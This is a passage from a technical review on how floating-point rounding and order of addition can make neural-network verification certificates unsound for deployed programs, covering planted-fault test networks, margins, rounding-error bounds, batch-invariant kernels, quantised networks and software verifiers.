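Interval bounds computed with outward rounding are valid for the real-valued model in whatever order the verifier adds, but Szász and colleagues proved that they can miss outputs of the program. If the verifier adds 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. A program that adds 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier used the program's order, outward rounding would give [0, 2], which contains both results.

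Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds contain the program's output if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the program and uses the same number format. If the order can vary, a lower bound is still valid when the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest output. That order is difficult to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest output, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Linear bound methods such as CROWN have the same weakness because their final step also adds numbers in some order.

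To test existing verifiers, researchers modified a digit classifier so that its answers depended on the number format in some versions and on the order of addition in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 was enough to switch between these two accuracies.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. Every configuration missed the fault in the version that depended on the number format and in the hardest of the three order-dependent versions, so none of the verifiers was sound for the deployed program. All ten found the fault in the easiest order-dependent version and four found it in the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

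None of the eight environments tested triggered the fault in the hardest version, so that result is partly hypothetical. In the number format case, switching between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers did trigger the fault. In both cases, however, someone had built the network to exploit the difference between the verified model and the program that runs.

### Violated certificates without planted faults

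Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for the same problem in two networks with ordinary adversarial training and nothing planted in them. One classified handwritten digits and the other classified small colour photographs. They used MIPVerify as the verifier and ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers.

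1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the classification is robust.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed input where the margin is almost as low as possible.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, stay within the allowed set, and run the program each time to see whether the classification changes.

Jia and Rinard tested five implementations on 32 images from each of two datasets. They found an input that violated the verified claim in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, had violations in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four implementations together had violations in 50 of 256 cases.

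All the violations occurred where the margin was close to zero. The random search succeeded in every case where the correct class led by less than 8.3·10⁻⁷ at the starting input, and in no case where it led by more than 3.2·10⁻⁴.

Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases do not measure how often certificates fail on ordinary images. Some of the violations may also come from rounding errors in MIPVerify. But the five implementations had very different numbers of violations on the same images, so the choice of implementation mattered.

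The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds acted as an accidental safety margin. A complete verifier has no such margin, because it can certify a network right up to the point where the specification fails.

### Why retraining leads to a zero margin

Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs with almost no margin, but retraining may produce such inputs without a search. This is an inference from the training objective, since their experiments did not include repaired networks.

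Suppose retraining finds the smallest weight change that corrects every listed counterexample. If the satisfaction function were positive at all the listed points, a smaller change would also work, because the weights could move slightly back towards the original network and every point would still pass. So the function must be exactly 0 at one or more of these points, and the margin over the whole input set cannot be positive. If a verifier then proves that the margin is not negative, the margin is exactly 0.

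The penalty μ·max(0, −s) has the same effect, because it vanishes once s reaches 0, leaving only the pull towards the original network. The spike network therefore ends up at k = 1000, where whether the program passes can depend on the number format alone.

Real training takes steps of finite size, so it may stop a little beyond the boundary. Boetius and colleagues trained for a small positive value at each listed point, which also helps but does not guarantee a positive margin between the points.

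### Requiring a margin

The simplest remedy is to verify a stricter condition, s ≥ m instead of s ≥ 0. Then the program's value cannot fall below 0 if it never differs from the model's by more than m. Any verifier that is sound for the real-valued model can check this condition, and the loop can retrain for it too. Verification is about as hard as before, but fewer networks will pass. For the spike network, m = 0.0005 means lowering k to 999.5 instead of 1000.

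Choosing m is difficult. Jia and Rinard warn against using a value that merely looks large enough, because a network's weights can magnify its rounding errors along with its scores. They make the same objection to verifying a slightly larger box of inputs and then claiming robustness for the original one. As with pruning, the guarantee needs a proven limit on the difference over the whole input set; measuring the difference in tests is not enough.

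### A rounding bound that covers every order

Classical error analysis provides such a limit for a single weighted sum. If a program multiplies n weights wᵢ by n inputs xᵢ and adds the products, the error is at most

γₙ·Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, with γₙ = nu/(1 − nu).

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever order the terms are added in. Rounding in each operation multiplies the term by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, and the product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most γₙ. Adding the largest possible errors of all the terms gives the bound.

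For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, n is 3 and the absolute values of the terms add up to 2²⁵ + 1. Since γ₃ is about 3·2⁻²⁴, the error bound is about 6. The exact result is 1, so the program's output must lie between about −5 and 7. Every order of addition gives an output in this range, including the output of 0, whose error is 1.

The same calculation gives m for the spike network with 32-bit numbers. When k is close to 1000, the absolute values of the four terms in the final sum add up to at most 1 + 301 + 600 + 299 = 1,201, so the rounding error in that sum is at most γ₄·1,201, or about 0.00029. Rounding in the hidden units, including the stored values of 0.699, 0.7 and 0.701, adds at most about 0.00019. The total is just under 0.0005, so the network with k = 999.5 meets its specification in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever order the program adds the final terms in.

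The formula assumes that the program rounds each operation to the nearest number the format can represent, that no value overflows (becomes too large for the format), and that nu is less than 1. Products very close to zero need a tiny extra allowance. The formula also assumes that the program computes these particular products and adds them, which the Winograd algorithm does not do.

In a deep network, each layer's errors carry into the next, and worst-case bounds on the errors can become far larger than the errors themselves. Yao, Su and colleagues (*TAO*, 2026) used such bounds to check whether an outside provider had run the right model. For transformers, the differences they measured between graphics processors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. They consider it impractical to carry the bounds through a whole deep model, so they apply them to one operation at a time.

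In one of their experiments, they altered the internal values of BERT-large, a language model, while keeping each change within the worst-case rounding bound. This produced a chosen wrong prediction in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how close the target's score was to begin with. When they kept the changes within limits based on measured differences, no attempt succeeded. A verifier that allowed for worst-case rounding in every operation would therefore have to leave many of this model's predictions undecided, even though ordinary rounding errors seem far too small to change them.

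### Certification under floating-point execution

For smaller networks, the bounds can remain useful after passing through every layer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts from a Lipschitz bound L on the gap between the scores of two classes. In exact arithmetic, a classification is robust to input changes of size ε if this gap is larger than L·ε for every competing class.

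The same test is unsound for the program, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound of the real-valued model and subtracts two rounding errors:

g(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here g(x) is the gap that the program computed at x. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε of x. The method obtains both by bounding the error after each layer by α·D + β, where D is the error bound from the previous layer, α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a change in its input, and β bounds the rounding error that the layer adds. It also proves that no value overflows.

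The table shows the share of test inputs certified for four of the six models, all with 32-bit numbers. For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers before deployment and used the measured values to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit program | 32-bit program, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
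| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. It removes few certificates on most models but more than half of them on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes this loss to the task rather than the network's size, because a letter classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points. The method certified no inputs when it used 16-bit numbers.

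Linear bounds can lose even more verified accuracy when they account for rounding. Murray compared the method with a GPU version of DeepPoly. In a configuration that still underestimated 32-bit rounding, DeepPoly kept 99.6% of its verified accuracy on the digit model but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four image models.

Murray's certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks, but it does not cover routines that merge several operations or are specific to one type of hardware. It certifies small regions around individual inputs. On a region as large as that of property 2 of ACAS Xu, a single Lipschitz bound would probably be too loose to prove anything, but the rounding bounds might still supply the required margin m for another verifier.

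### Fixing the order of execution

If the program always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can compute its bounds in that order, and those bounds then hold for the program by the result of Szász and colleagues. Developers of large language models already fix the order for other reasons, such as making errors easier to trace.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines a routine as batch-invariant if, in a fixed hardware and software environment, the output for an input is bit-for-bit identical regardless of the batch size, the other inputs in the batch and the input's position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for training and running a large language model, with little loss of speed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to different numbers of graphics processors. It arranges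 each sum as a fixed tree of pairwise additions, so every addition is the same whether the work is split among two, four or eight processors.

According to *BlockLock* (2026), each operation needs its own specialised routine for each type of hardware. Fixing the order of calculations within each routine is also not enough if the program chooses between routines by batch size, so *Detent* (2026) fixes that choice as well.

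A fixed order is feasible even for very large models, but it only makes the output repeatable. A single-precision program that always adds 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right will return 0 every time, although the exact answer is 1. The verifier still has to reproduce the order, the number format and the rounding rules, and nobody has a verifier that can handle a large language model. For a network as small as those of ACAS Xu, a plain loop on a single processor core has a fixed order, as long as the compiler does not rearrange it. The certificate then applies to that program, but no longer applies if a later version runs on different hardware or with a different library.

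### Integer and fixed-point networks

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, because it involves no rounding. With 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is always 1. Fixed-point numbers extend this to fractions. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines them as integers of limited size divided by a fixed power of two, 2ᶠ.

Multiplication still needs rounding, because the product of two such numbers can have up to 2f binary digits after the point. The verifier has to round in the same places as the program. The developer must also prevent overflow. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) explains that, with a given number of bits, using more digits before the point reduces the risk of overflow but leaves fewer for precision.

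Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If all weights are multiples of one step size and all inputs to a layer are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If the rounding error is always less than half of that product, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact result, whichever library or processor is used. This requires only a rough limit on the error, but the steps may have to be coarse, and the network must be trained to work with them.

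The main obstacle is how long verification takes. Giacobbe and colleagues needed hours even for a small quantised classifier. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that verifying quantised graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. This class contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems.

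### Verifying the program code

One can give the program itself to a software verifier, which checks whether code can reach a forbidden state, instead of adapting the network. Software verifiers apply the rules of floating-point arithmetic to each operation, so they can find faults that do not exist in the real-valued model. For example, the function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at an input about 3·10⁻⁶ higher.

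Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answer was known for each program. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. Four tools made errors. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC solved the most programs, 162.

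The tools did best on single layers, solving 42% of cases on average. On 296 cases with small control networks from the verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. These networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units in six layers, would be about as large as these tools can handle. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, the number of errors fell from ten to zero, but the number of programs solved also fell, from 231 to 114.

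A "holds" verdict from a sound software verifier would cover the number format and the order of operations written in the code, but it would still depend on the compiler and processor following the rules of the language. For networks with functions such as tanh, it would also depend on a mathematical library, whose results can differ between systems. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they need only additions, multiplications and comparisons.

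### The gap without an adversary

The gap between the verified model and the program is usually tiny for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray used PGD to attack three ordinarily trained image classifiers whose certificates assumed exact arithmetic, searching for test images on which the 32-bit program violated the certificate. The search found none at the usual sizes of input change. Specially chosen inputs did produce violations, but only when the certified change was between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, which is far too small to matter in practice. After Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, the same search found violations for 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks.

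Manino and colleagues provide similar evidence about counterexamples. Competition verifiers had found violations in 208 of the cases they translated into C, and in 206 of these, a counterexample also violated the specification in the C program. This suggests that violations rarely depend on rounding, though the test does not cover "holds" verdicts.

Most test images in Murray's experiments had plenty of slack, but this may be less true of a repaired network, because retraining with the smallest possible change leaves no slack at the worst point of the input set. An attack on the deployed program can reveal some of the resulting violations.

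How much such a violation matters depends on the specification. If s is −10⁻⁶ for property 2, "clear of conflict" has the highest score by a millionth. The system issues the advice with the lowest score, so the violation does not change what the aircraft does. In a robustness specification, the sign of s decides the class, so a value of −10⁻⁶ means a wrong answer. In both cases, requiring a small margin is an easy precaution when the developers trained the network themselves. If the weights come from someone who might want the verifier to give a wrong result, the margin is reliable only if there is a proof that rounding errors cannot exceed it.
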